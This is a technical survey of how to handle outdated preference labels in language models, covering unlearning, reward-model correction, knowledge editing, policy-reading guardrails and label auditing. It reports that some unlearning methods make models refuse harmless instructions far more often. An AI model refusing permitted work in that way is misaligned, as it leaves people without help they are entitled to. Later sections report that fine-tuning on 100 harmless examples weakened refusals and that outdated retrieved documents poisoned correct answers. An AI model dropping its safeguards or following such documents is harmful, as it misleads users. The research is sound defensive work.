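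$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta N_f}\sum_{\text{forget set}} \log\big(1 + \rho^{\beta}\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference model is the model before unlearning, so the ratio $\rho$ starts at 1 and falls as the response becomes less probable. Apart from a constant factor, TRACE uses the same formula to suppress a response. The gradient is that of gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight:

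$$W = \frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

If the probability of a response has fallen tenfold, $\rho = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\rho^\beta$ is about 0.79 and the weight is $1.59/1.79 \approx 0.89$. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is $0.2/1.1 \approx 0.18$.

| Fall in the response's probability | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tenfold | 0.89 | 0.18 |
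| Hundredfold | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Ten-billionfold | 0.18 | Almost 0 |

Even at $\beta = 0.1$, the weight can shrink fast enough to help, because $\rho$ compares the probabilities of whole responses, which are products of the probabilities of their words. If each word in a 100-word response becomes about 21% less probable, the whole response becomes ten billion times less probable.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while with NPO the distance grows only logarithmically. They tested both methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-2-7B on all the authors, tried to remove some of them, and compared the result with a model trained without those authors. When they removed 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retention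 term produced a model that passed a statistical test for similarity to the one trained without them and kept most of its general ability. The test can only detect differences between the two models, so passing it doesn't prove that they are the same.

NPO did less well in Yang and colleagues' comparison, where it removed only about a third of the Harry Potter knowledge and lowered another model's score on hazardous biology questions only from 63.7% to 62.7%. Their own method, CALIBURN, weights each word by how confidently the model still predicts it, so it doesn't need a reference model.

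### Choosing which examples to unlearn

NPO treats every example in the forget set as worth removing. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, tested this assumption by unlearning 150 random groups of 32 bad responses from each of three datasets. Some groups made the model better and others made it worse. Their method, U2A (Unlearning to Align), which first appeared in 2025, therefore estimates what each example contributes:

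$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\,\big\langle \nabla J,\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big\rangle$$

$J$ measures how well the model's behaviour matches human preferences, $\Delta J$ is the change from unlearning one example, and $\omega$ is the weight of that example. If making the response more probable would lower $J$, the dot product is negative and unlearning the response should raise $J$. U2A starts with the 1,000 to 2,000 examples with the largest expected gains, unlearns them, adjusts their weights and looks for more, for up to ten rounds. A penalty on the weights keeps the number of selected examples small.

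Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of good and bad responses, then tried to make them unlearn most of the bad ones. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, and its first three result columns are for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

| Method | Average reward | Harmful answers | Perplexity | Average reward, UltraFeedback |
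|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −19.8 | 85% | 7.6 | −5.0 |
| Retrained without the forget set | −17.9 | 74% | 10.4 | −3.3 |
| Gradient ascent on the whole forget set | −18.0 | 83% | 20.4 | −4.8 |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | −7.6 | 16% | 17.9 | 1.1 |
| PPO | −8.6 | 3% | – | −1.3 |
| DPO | −7.2 | 0% | – | −0.3 |

U2A gave far fewer harmful answers than a model retrained without the bad responses, which still gave them 74% of the time. That is good for safety, but unlearning is supposed to match the retrained model. U2A goes well beyond removing the influence of the bad responses and pushes the model away from them. A developer who only wants a dropped style rule to stop mattering could end up with a model that avoids the old style.

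The gains also came with a loss of fluency, as perplexity rose from 7.6 to 17.9 on SafeRLHF and from 3.9 to 9.4 on UltraFeedback. Feng and colleagues report no test of general knowledge, but in the TRACE experiments U2A lowered the HellaSwag score by only 0.6 points.

Feng and colleagues promote U2A as a method that needs little compute and no good responses to learn from. One pass over SafeRLHF took 18 minutes with either U2A or DPO, and 186 minutes with PPO, including its reward model. But an outdated preference pair often already contains a good response, which U2A would ignore. When Feng and colleagues added 60% as many good responses as DPO used, the UltraFeedback reward rose from 1.1 to about 2.4.

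U2A also needs an up-to-date measure of $J$. If a developer calculates $J$ with a reward model trained on the outdated labels, U2A will choose examples that make the model match the old preferences better.

### Starting with the reward model

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can't unlearn a preference label directly from a language model trained with a separate reward model, because the label compares two responses and the language model produces one at a time. The paper's method, XRLHF, corrects the reward model first.

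It begins with 500 prompts that the researchers held back from training. They scored the language model's responses and marked those below a threshold as unsatisfactory, which applied to 24–29% of them. For each unsatisfactory response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$, the software then searches for the training pairs behind it:

$$\phi(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \sum_i \omega_i\,\big[\phi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i, y_{l,i})\big], \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

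Here $\phi$ is the list of numbers that the reward model computes just before its final score. The software adds the nearest pairs one by one until a weighted average of them matches the response's numbers exactly or as closely as the data allows. Since the final score is a weighted sum of these numbers, if the match is exact, the response's high score equals the same weighted average of the score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

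The researchers use gradient ascent to unlearn these pairs from the reward model. They then train the language model to score well under the corrected reward model on the prompts it had answered badly. A penalty keeps its behaviour on the remaining prompts close to what it was.

Liu and colleagues trained models of 1.3 to 7 billion weights on dialogue and summarisation, using PPO or ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm. They then used XRLHF to unlearn only about 2% of the preference pairs in each case. On separate test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the models before unlearning to versions without reinforcement learning 67–71% of the time. After unlearning, this rose to 73–80%, with gains of 4 to 13 points.

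The penalty is essential. This table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model after XRLHF to the model before XRLHF on the 500 prompts.

| Version | Prompts with unsatisfactory responses | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 73–81% | 69–75% |
| Without the penalty | 84–92% | 32–46% |

The averages don't show how much the model lost without the penalty. In the dialogue experiment with the smallest model and PPO, 29.4% of the original responses were unsatisfactory. The published win rates imply that the version without the penalty won only about 20% of comparisons on the other prompts. The version with the penalty won about 67%, so it probably improved those responses too. The researchers tested neither version on general knowledge and didn't compare XRLHF with a reward model retrained without the pairs.

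That comparison would matter for outdated labels. If no other label bears on a pair, a retrained reward model might be close to indifferent between the two responses. Gradient ascent continues past that point. Its updates get stronger as the model's scores move away from the old label, and they can reverse the preference.

XRLHF can also identify pairs whose labels are correct. In one example, a model recommends leggings for a job interview, and the software traces this to a pair about comfortable casual trousers. The label was reasonable for that pair's prompt. Deleting every pair that XRLHF identifies could therefore remove good labels.

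### What the experiments removed

Zhang and colleagues removed invented biographies, which stood in for private data, and Yang and colleagues removed hazardous and copyrighted material. Feng and colleagues removed harmful or low-quality responses, and Liu and colleagues removed pairs that had misled the model. None of the four studies removed preference labels for being outdated. TRACE comes closest because it suppresses pairs that break a revised rule.

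*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) removed knowledge of deprecated APIs from models, rather than outdated preference labels. Deprecated APIs are commands that a software library's makers have advised programmers to stop using. Commands deprecated after a model's training cutoff were much harder to remove than those deprecated before it. One likely reason is that the training data already included warnings and replacements for the earlier deprecations, but showed the later ones only in normal use. The most recent changes may therefore be the hardest to unlearn.

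### Refusals and missing answers

Suppressing a response can also suppress harmless ones that resemble it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that safety training can turn harmless wording in harmful examples into a signal to refuse. If a developer trains a model to unlearn specific doses of ibuprofen, for instance, the model might start to refuse any question containing "how much".

Some unlearning methods make this worse by steering the model towards refusal. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), one such method raised a 7-billion-weight model's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 8.6% to 37.5%, while steering in a random direction raised it by only one percentage point. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the removed authors, it also gave that answer to common-sense questions.

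NPO avoids this problem, but when asked about a removed author, the model produced a fluent sentence with the wrong details. Zhang and colleagues wanted this, since a model that had never seen the author would also have to guess. For NATO, however, the model could replace the outdated "30" with "27", which is also wrong. *Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning* (2025) recommends teaching new material before removing the old, because teaching it afterwards disrupted the forgetting in its experiments.

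The choice of forget set also affects how much unlearning damages the model. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), asking a model to forget things it had never memorised removed nothing and severely reduced its general ability. Memorised data left out of the request stayed in the model. A developer with a list of outdated labels should therefore check which old answers the model still gives before unlearning the whole list.

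### Replacing a single fact

Knowledge editing changes one fact by adjusting a model's weights, often in only a few layers. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. An edit could change (NATO, number of members, 30) to (NATO, number of members, 32). The paper's three tests for an edit are whether the model gives the new answer, still gives it when someone rephrases the question, and answers unrelated questions as before.

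*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested how well model editing works in practice. It used several editing methods to correct wrong answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, then asked the same questions again under a standard question-answering procedure. The edited models got 38.5% right on average, far below the results in earlier papers. The errors were not specifically outdated facts. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) collects real factual updates and tests whether a model can reason from them. For example, if the coach of Paris Saint-Germain changes from Tuchel to Luis Enrique, the answer to "Which country is the club's coach from?" should change from Germany to Spain.

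Editing gets harder as the number of facts grows. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) found that after 8,000 edits in batches of 20, three well-known methods (ROME, MEND and MEMIT) had succeeded on fewer than half. Editing could still be useful for a single urgent correction, but given the 38.5% result, a developer has to check even that one.

### Whether the old behaviour returns

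Unlearned material often comes back during later training, even unrelated training. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on school mathematics and, separately, on news articles. Both kinds of training restored knowledge that NPO had removed. RMU, a method that alters a model's internal representations, removed more at first, but its effect wore off faster.

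Retraining a model on the forget set itself is a harder test of unlearning. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers quickly recovered what they had lost. A developer could easily cause this by accident with outdated labels, for instance by unlearning them from a model but leaving them in the dataset for the next round of training.

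*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more durable result. Its method, JensUn, was the only one tested that kept the removed facts from returning, and it needed 400 training steps instead of the default 200 to do so. After further fine-tuning on unrelated data, the model answered 3% of questions about the removed facts correctly, and its general responses were about as good as before unlearning. In a tougher test, the model was retrained on some of the removed topics, and its accuracy on the others was 5% after 200 steps of retraining and 15% after 1,000.

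Old knowledge can also resurface after unlearning without further training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasising keywords in a prompt could revive supposedly forgotten answers. Methods that disrupted the model enough to prevent this tended to damage its other abilities. Pretrained knowledge may be especially persistent, since *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* found that models lost it more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning. A model could therefore unlearn a preference label about NATO but keep the older figure from pretraining.

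Edits have the same weakness. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning usually removed some of them. Updating all the weights did more damage than LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found edited facts less stable than pretrained ones, perhaps because an edit sits in a few layers and relies on one phrasing of the fact. Leaving the edited layers out of later fine-tuning helped, but whoever does the fine-tuning has to know which layers were edited.

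## Supplying rules and facts when the model runs

Relabelling and unlearning both require another round of training each time the rules change, and OpenAI and Anthropic revise their rules often enough for the repeated training to become a burden. A developer can instead train a model once to apply whatever rule appears in its prompt, then supply the current rules with every request. When a rule changes, the developer edits the text without changing the model's weights.

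### Where the rule is stored

A video game forum might ban all posts that explain how to cheat, then decide to allow them for single-player games. The changes it then has to make depend on how its guardrail works.

A classifier trained on fixed categories will keep blocking single-player cheats until someone relabels the posts and retrains it. Some classifiers of this kind allow small adjustments. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer can exempt any of the 14 categories in Meta's Llama Guard, but that structural changes require retraining.

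OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the text of safety rules to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model then recalls the relevant text while reasoning about a request. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the motive is that putting the complete rules in every prompt takes up a lot of space and slows the model down, and the model may still miss the instruction that matters. But a model that has memorised the forum's old rule will still recall that version after the rule changes. Rule-based rewards have the same limit, because the new text affects the language model only through training.

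The remaining design supplies the rule with each request, and is the only one where editing the rule's text is enough to change the verdicts.

| Design | Where the rule is | What a revision requires |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with fixed categories | Implicit in the labels | New labels and retraining |
| Deliberative alignment | Memorised during training | Retraining on the new text |
| Rule supplied with each request | In the prompt | Editing the text |

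The new text affects only the model that reads it. A guardrail can block a chatbot's answer, but it can't supply one that the chatbot refuses to give. Editing the guardrail's text may therefore be enough when a rule becomes stricter, but when a rule becomes looser, the chatbot also needs the new rule in its own prompt, or more training.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guardrail of this last kind, in October 2025. It takes a written policy and the content to check, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Its two versions, with about 120 billion and about 20 billion weights, are based on the company's general-purpose gpt-oss models. The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdicts under a written policy matched those of human experts.

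OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for an internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, each model received several written policies at once and scored a point only if it judged the text correctly under all of them. OpenAI calls this multi-policy accuracy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
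| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The larger model's score of 46.3% means that it made at least one mistake on more than half of the texts. A score below 50% can still be much better than chance, since tossing a coin would get ten verdicts right in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. Small error rates compound across policies, as they do across the propositions in rule-based rewards. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of written policies, but if the errors are independent, 46.3% corresponds to about 86% accuracy on each of five policies, 93% on each of ten or 96% on each of twenty. If the errors cluster on the same difficult texts, accuracy on each policy is lower.

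Training the gpt-oss models to read rules raised the larger one's score by 14 points and the smaller one's by 11.5. Their lead over GPT-5 Thinking is less impressive, because the smaller model is ahead by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5 Thinking did slightly better than both on ToxicChat, where the models received one short set of instructions.

OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. If a rule has been stable for years and the labels already exist, such a classifier may be the better choice. A new rule has no labels yet, so a model that can read the rule has a clear advantage.

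The written reasoning is only a partial check on whether the model applied the current text. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented content, such as wording that doesn't reflect the written policy in the prompt.

### When the model ignores the new text

Putting a new rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking content that violated a rule and deleting only that rule from the prompt, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guardrail, did so in only 36%. When the researchers deleted every rule, all three models tested mostly answered "safe". DynaGuard therefore does respond to whether the prompt contains rules, but it often keeps its verdict when only the relevant rule is missing.

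*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, also found that specialised guardrails did badly. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's complete rules. The general-purpose model that the researchers used as its base scored 0.44 with the same rules. Shieldstral, whose makers trained it to accept different rules, scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its base model. Fewer than 30 of these posts broke the rules, so the F1 scores are rough. But Shieldstral flagged 34% of the posts, while human reviewers flagged 2.7%.

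One remedy is SingGuard's method of training on the same content under edited rules. Its developers, at the Chinese company Ant Group, also varied how the rules appeared, showing the full list, a part of it, a single rule or a reworded version, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar headings or their order. *SingGuard* compares the result with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, on four groups of 500 examples:

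| Content and rules | Right verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally unsafe, and a new rule bans it | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Normally safe, but a new rule bans it | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Normally unsafe, but no rule in the prompt bans it | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Normally safe, and no rule in the prompt bans it | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Average | | 64.7% | 74.2% |

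All of SingGuard's improvement comes from enforcing new bans, not from dropping old ones. It still flagged 28% of normally unsafe content that no rule in the prompt prohibited, compared with 8% of normally safe content. The difference of about 20 points roughly measures how much its original training still overrides the prompt. SingGuard also missed 43% of the normally safe content that a new rule banned, so a developer couldn't depend on it alone to enforce an urgent change.

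### Training on pairs of rules

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an image guardrail directly on such contrasts. They first had three AI models record observable facts about each image, such as whether it shows exposed body parts or a medical setting, and took the majority answer. A program then applied each rule to these facts to produce the label. If a rule changes, the program can recompute every label without another look at the images, as long as the new rule depends only on facts already recorded.

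The researchers then paired prompts that contain the same image but different rules. A photograph from a medical textbook might be acceptable under a rule for medical education and prohibited under one for a family website. Besides the usual loss for wrong answers, training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(\text{unsafe} \mid q^{+}) - s(\text{unsafe} \mid q^{-})\,]\big)$$

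Here $q^+$ is the prompt with the rule that prohibits the image, $q^-$ is the prompt with the rule that permits it, $s$ is the model's score for the answer "unsafe", and $m$ is the required margin. With a margin of 1, scores of 2.0 for $q^+$ and 1.8 for $q^-$ give a loss of 0.8. A model that reacts only to the nudity gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is 1, and it has to use the rule to reduce that loss.

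Ordinary measures can hide this kind of failure. On a test where half of the right answers are "unsafe", a model that labels everything unsafe gets an F1 score of 67%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B comes close to this on part of Song and colleagues' test, with an F1 of 65.9% and an accuracy of exactly 50%. They therefore add a Policy Shift Score, which counts an image only if the model judges it correctly under both the rule that permits it and the rule that prohibits it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 2.0%.

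| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 52.6% | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, after training | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| People | 89.0% | 90.1% | – |

These figures average two halves of the test. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 86.3% accurate on the families of rules used in training and 69.9% accurate on rules held out of training. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model would handle a newly written rule.

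The model's added flexibility seems to come from the paired loss. Training on the same extra examples without it gave an average F1 of 59.2%, which is worse than skipping that stage of training altogether. With the paired loss, the Policy Shift Score on unfamiliar rules rose from 57.5% to 70.4%, while the score on familiar rules fell from 83.1% to 73.8%. That trade-off is reasonable for a developer who expects to revise the rules often, but poor if the rules rarely change.

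### Storing corrections as rules

The methods so far require somebody to write the new rule. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to turn mistakes reported by users into general rules, for example that professionals in confidential roles may share information that is already public. If similar cases have received opposite verdicts, the software adds narrower rules, such as that colleagues may share details for routine coordination but not a client's insurance records without a clear need. The guardrail itself stays the same, but it receives the rules most relevant to each new case.

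A single mistaken report could produce a bad general rule, so the software calculates its confidence in each one:

$$\text{Confidence} = Q_\delta\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+c)\big)$$

The numbers $s$ and $c$ count the cases that have supported and contradicted the rule. The Beta distribution describes how accurate the rule might be given this evidence, and $Q_\delta$ is the value that the rule's accuracy exceeds with probability $1-\delta$. When $\delta$ is 10%, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions has a confidence of 0.32, while one with ten supporting cases and no contradictions has 0.81. The guardrail receives only general rules whose confidence reaches a threshold.

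Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three sets of test cases about privacy and harmful actions by AI agents. The average F1 score rose from 0.818 without corrections to 0.962 with them. When the researchers reversed 20% of the corrections, LiSA scored 0.917 with the confidence check and 0.854 without it.

The right answers in these simulations never changed, so the experiment shows that a guardrail can learn local norms but doesn't test whether it can keep up when they change. The confidence formula could even delay its response to a change. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a rule has 50 supporting cases when the norm behind it changes. The guardrail would stop receiving that rule only after eight contradictions, whereas it would stop receiving a rule with ten supporting cases after one. Like the Bradley-Terry and DPO formulas, the confidence formula doesn't use dates, but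 a developer could discount older cases before adding up $s$ and $c$, as with older preference labels.

### Supplying current facts

Facts can go into the prompt too. A chatbot that learned the old number of NATO members can give the right answer if software retrieves a current page and places it before the question. *Stale-Document Poisoning* reports that four models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials. Retrieval can therefore correct an outdated answer without further training, but only if the retrieved page is current.

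*Stale-Document Poisoning* tests how models answer after reading outdated documents. It uses 317 cases in which official guidance had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. It counts an answer as poisoned only if the model was right without a document and wrong after reading an outdated one. On the medical questions, an outdated document with no instruction to trust it poisoned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

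With that instruction, the rates for four models across all four fields ranged from 17% to 91%. These higher figures partly measure obedience to the prompt. The 30% and 37% are better evidence of misplaced trust, although each comes from only about 50 questions. Greater knowledge doesn't seem to prevent the problem. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly by itself, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

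Changing the date of a question hardly changed the models' answers. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers showed models the same old document twice, giving the question a date when the advice was still valid and then one when it was outdated. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 to 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

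"Correct until April 2023" is therefore a much stronger warning than "Published in 2021" on a page that lists 30 NATO members. End dates would probably help with written policies too, because a prompt could just as easily contain last year's version of a rule.

Ranking newer documents higher before the model sees them also helps, but less. It reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the documents' dates were accurate, but only slightly when dates were missing. Wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

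### Costs and remaining problems

Reading rules takes time, especially if the model reasons about each one. SingGuard takes 0.43 seconds per item to answer directly and 7.28 seconds to work through the rules. A mixed mode, which reasons only when the first verdict is uncertain, takes 0.67 seconds and loses less than half a point of accuracy under changed rules. Reasoning can also worsen results. Song and colleagues found that it lowered PolicyShiftGuard-7B's average F1 from 76.9% to 64.6%.

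In some recent launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. To save time, it uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner checks. But these classifiers depend on fixed labels. If a new rule covers a subject those labels don't cover, the classifiers may not pass on the relevant content, which would prevent Safety Reasoner from applying the rule to it.

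Supplying Bluesky's complete rules to a model slows it only moderately. Majumdar and colleagues put those rules at about 3,000 words, and Meta's at 26,000. The open model Gemma 4 processed 61 posts a minute with short category descriptions, 49 with Bluesky's complete rules, and about 10 with past decisions as examples. For Gemini 3.5, the most accurate model in the study, examples worked about as well as rules, with an F1 score of 0.59 on the random posts compared with 0.60 for rules. Written rules are the better choice because they slow the model less, and because past decisions can go out of date like any other labels.

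Ambiguous wording is harder to fix. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed about whether a post was rude, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and often couldn't agree on which verdict was better. A developer who replaces one model with another may therefore change many verdicts without editing the rules. The test cases for a new rule should include some that fall between its definition and its exceptions, and a new model should have to pass them too.

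Finally, the labels used to train a model to read rules can also go out of date when facts or language change. A rule change doesn't make them wrong, as it can with ordinary safety labels, because each records whether content complies with a particular version of a rule. "This post breaks the forum's 2025 rule on cheating" stays true after the forum drops the rule. But if the raters didn't know that "gammon" had become an insult, the model will learn from their labels that a post using it complies with a rule against insults, and rewriting the rule may not correct that.

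## Recording label versions and testing an update

Most of the repairs described so far require information recorded when a rater gives the label. Age discounts need a date, for example, and the triage of old pairs works best with the text of both the old and new rules.

### What to store with each label

This made-up record comes from a health chatbot whose rule 12 forbids any discussion of medicines.

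| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? |
| Chosen response | "I can't discuss medicines." |
| Rejected response | "Yes, that's perfectly safe." |
| Topic | Medicines |
| Date of judgement | 14 March 2025 |
| Written policy | Version 3, rule 12 |
| Judged by | UK raters 118 and 204 |
| Repeat judgement | Both gave the same answer later that day |
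| Reason | The rejected response discusses a medicine, and its advice is wrong |
| Evidence | Patient leaflet for ibuprofen, 2024 edition |
| Review when | Rule 12 changes, or a new edition of the leaflet appears |

Suppose version 4 of the written policy changes rule 12 to require the chatbot to give general information about medicines. The developer searches 10,000 labels for those that cite rule 12 and finds 600, including the label for this pair, whose chosen response now breaks the rule. The recorded reason shows that the rejected response was also factually wrong, so the pair needs a new response. If the only recorded reason were "discusses a medicine", swapping the chosen and rejected labels would probably be right.

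Searching by rule number doesn't find the labels affected by a new ban. If version 5 is the first to forbid recommending herbal remedies, the affected labels cite no rule about them, because none existed when the raters gave those labels. The developer has to search by topic instead.

A version number is useful only if the text it refers to stays the same. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses to keep its customer-facing AI agents to their intended tasks. The guardrail's log records which version of the written policy applied to each decision. Before a version goes into use, the software copies its rules into a snapshot that later edits can't change.

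If an AI model gave the label, the record should include the exact model, its instructions and its knowledge cutoff. In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) tag every label in their document classifier with its source. If a source later turns out to be unreliable, the developer can use these tags to find all of its labels.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes something similar to the review trigger, but for whole systems. A reward report is a living document that tracks what a system is meant to optimise and the assumptions behind that choice. The paper argues that a series of static descriptions isn't enough, partly because these leave out what evidence would challenge the designers' assumptions.

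Documentation for a whole dataset can't replace a record for each label. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) date their dataset summaries because summaries are hard to keep relevant when the data keeps changing. They add that much of a summary stays valid as long as the dataset's uses and structure stay the same. This doesn't fit preference labels well, because some of them can go out of date even when the file hasn't changed.

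A developer who reuses a public preference dataset should look for these fields before training on it. If the labels have no dates, the dataset's release date shows only the latest they could have been made. If there is no rule version, the published instructions to raters are the best substitute.

### How many labels to check

A small random sample can show whether a dataset has a serious problem. If 5% of its labels are outdated, the chance that a sample of 59 contains at least one of them is:

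$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

An auditor who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%. Finding one is less informative, because the true rate could then be anything from almost zero to about 9%. To estimate a rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a larger sample:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456.2$$

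That means checking 457 labels, whether the dataset holds 50,000 or 5 million. The rarer a problem is, the more labels have to be checked to find it. If 1% of labels are outdated, checking 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The auditor can find more outdated labels with the same amount of work by checking fast-changing topics more heavily. If 10% of a dataset's labels concern such topics, and 30% of those are outdated compared with 1% of the rest, then 3.9% of all the labels are outdated.

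| Sample of 460 labels | From fast-changing topics | Outdated labels found | Margin of error for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46 | About 18 | ±1.8 points |
| Split evenly | 230 | About 71 | ±1.3 points |

The even split finds four times as many outdated labels. It also gives a better estimate if the auditor weights each group by its share of the dataset. Without the weights, the auditor would estimate a rate of 15% (71 out of 460). The auditor should still check some labels on topics that seem stable, because few people would have listed phone calls from relatives as a fast-changing topic before voice cloning became easy.

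### How an update undoes earlier training

Training on corrected labels, like training on new facts, can change answers that were already right. Refusals seem especially fragile. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning all of a model's weights on just 100 harmless examples badly weakened its refusals. Even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training, more than 52% of harmful requests in a standard test then succeeded.

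Factual knowledge seems to hold up better. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture. They counted individual answers that went from right to wrong, because remembering one fact, such as the name of a US president, doesn't make up for forgetting another.

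Average scores can hide many of these changes, which researchers call negative flips. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted them in real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
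| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 points | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55%) |

Some of the flips on multiple-choice tests are lucky guesses that didn't happen twice. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of all questions affected in this way as:

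$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{old}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{new}})$$

Here $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' accuracies and $k$ is the number of options. The fraction estimates how often the old model guessed right, and the second factor is how often the new model is wrong. Llama 3 answered 31.7% of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly and Llama 3.1 answered 31.1%. With ten options per question, the formula gives 5.2%, or about 157 questions, so lucky guesses could explain more than half of the 277 flips.

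These updates replaced whole models, so they probably changed more than training on a few hundred relabelled pairs would. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that would identify the affected answers in advance, such as the new model's low confidence in an answer. None worked for every kind of task, so developers still have to test the new version's answers.

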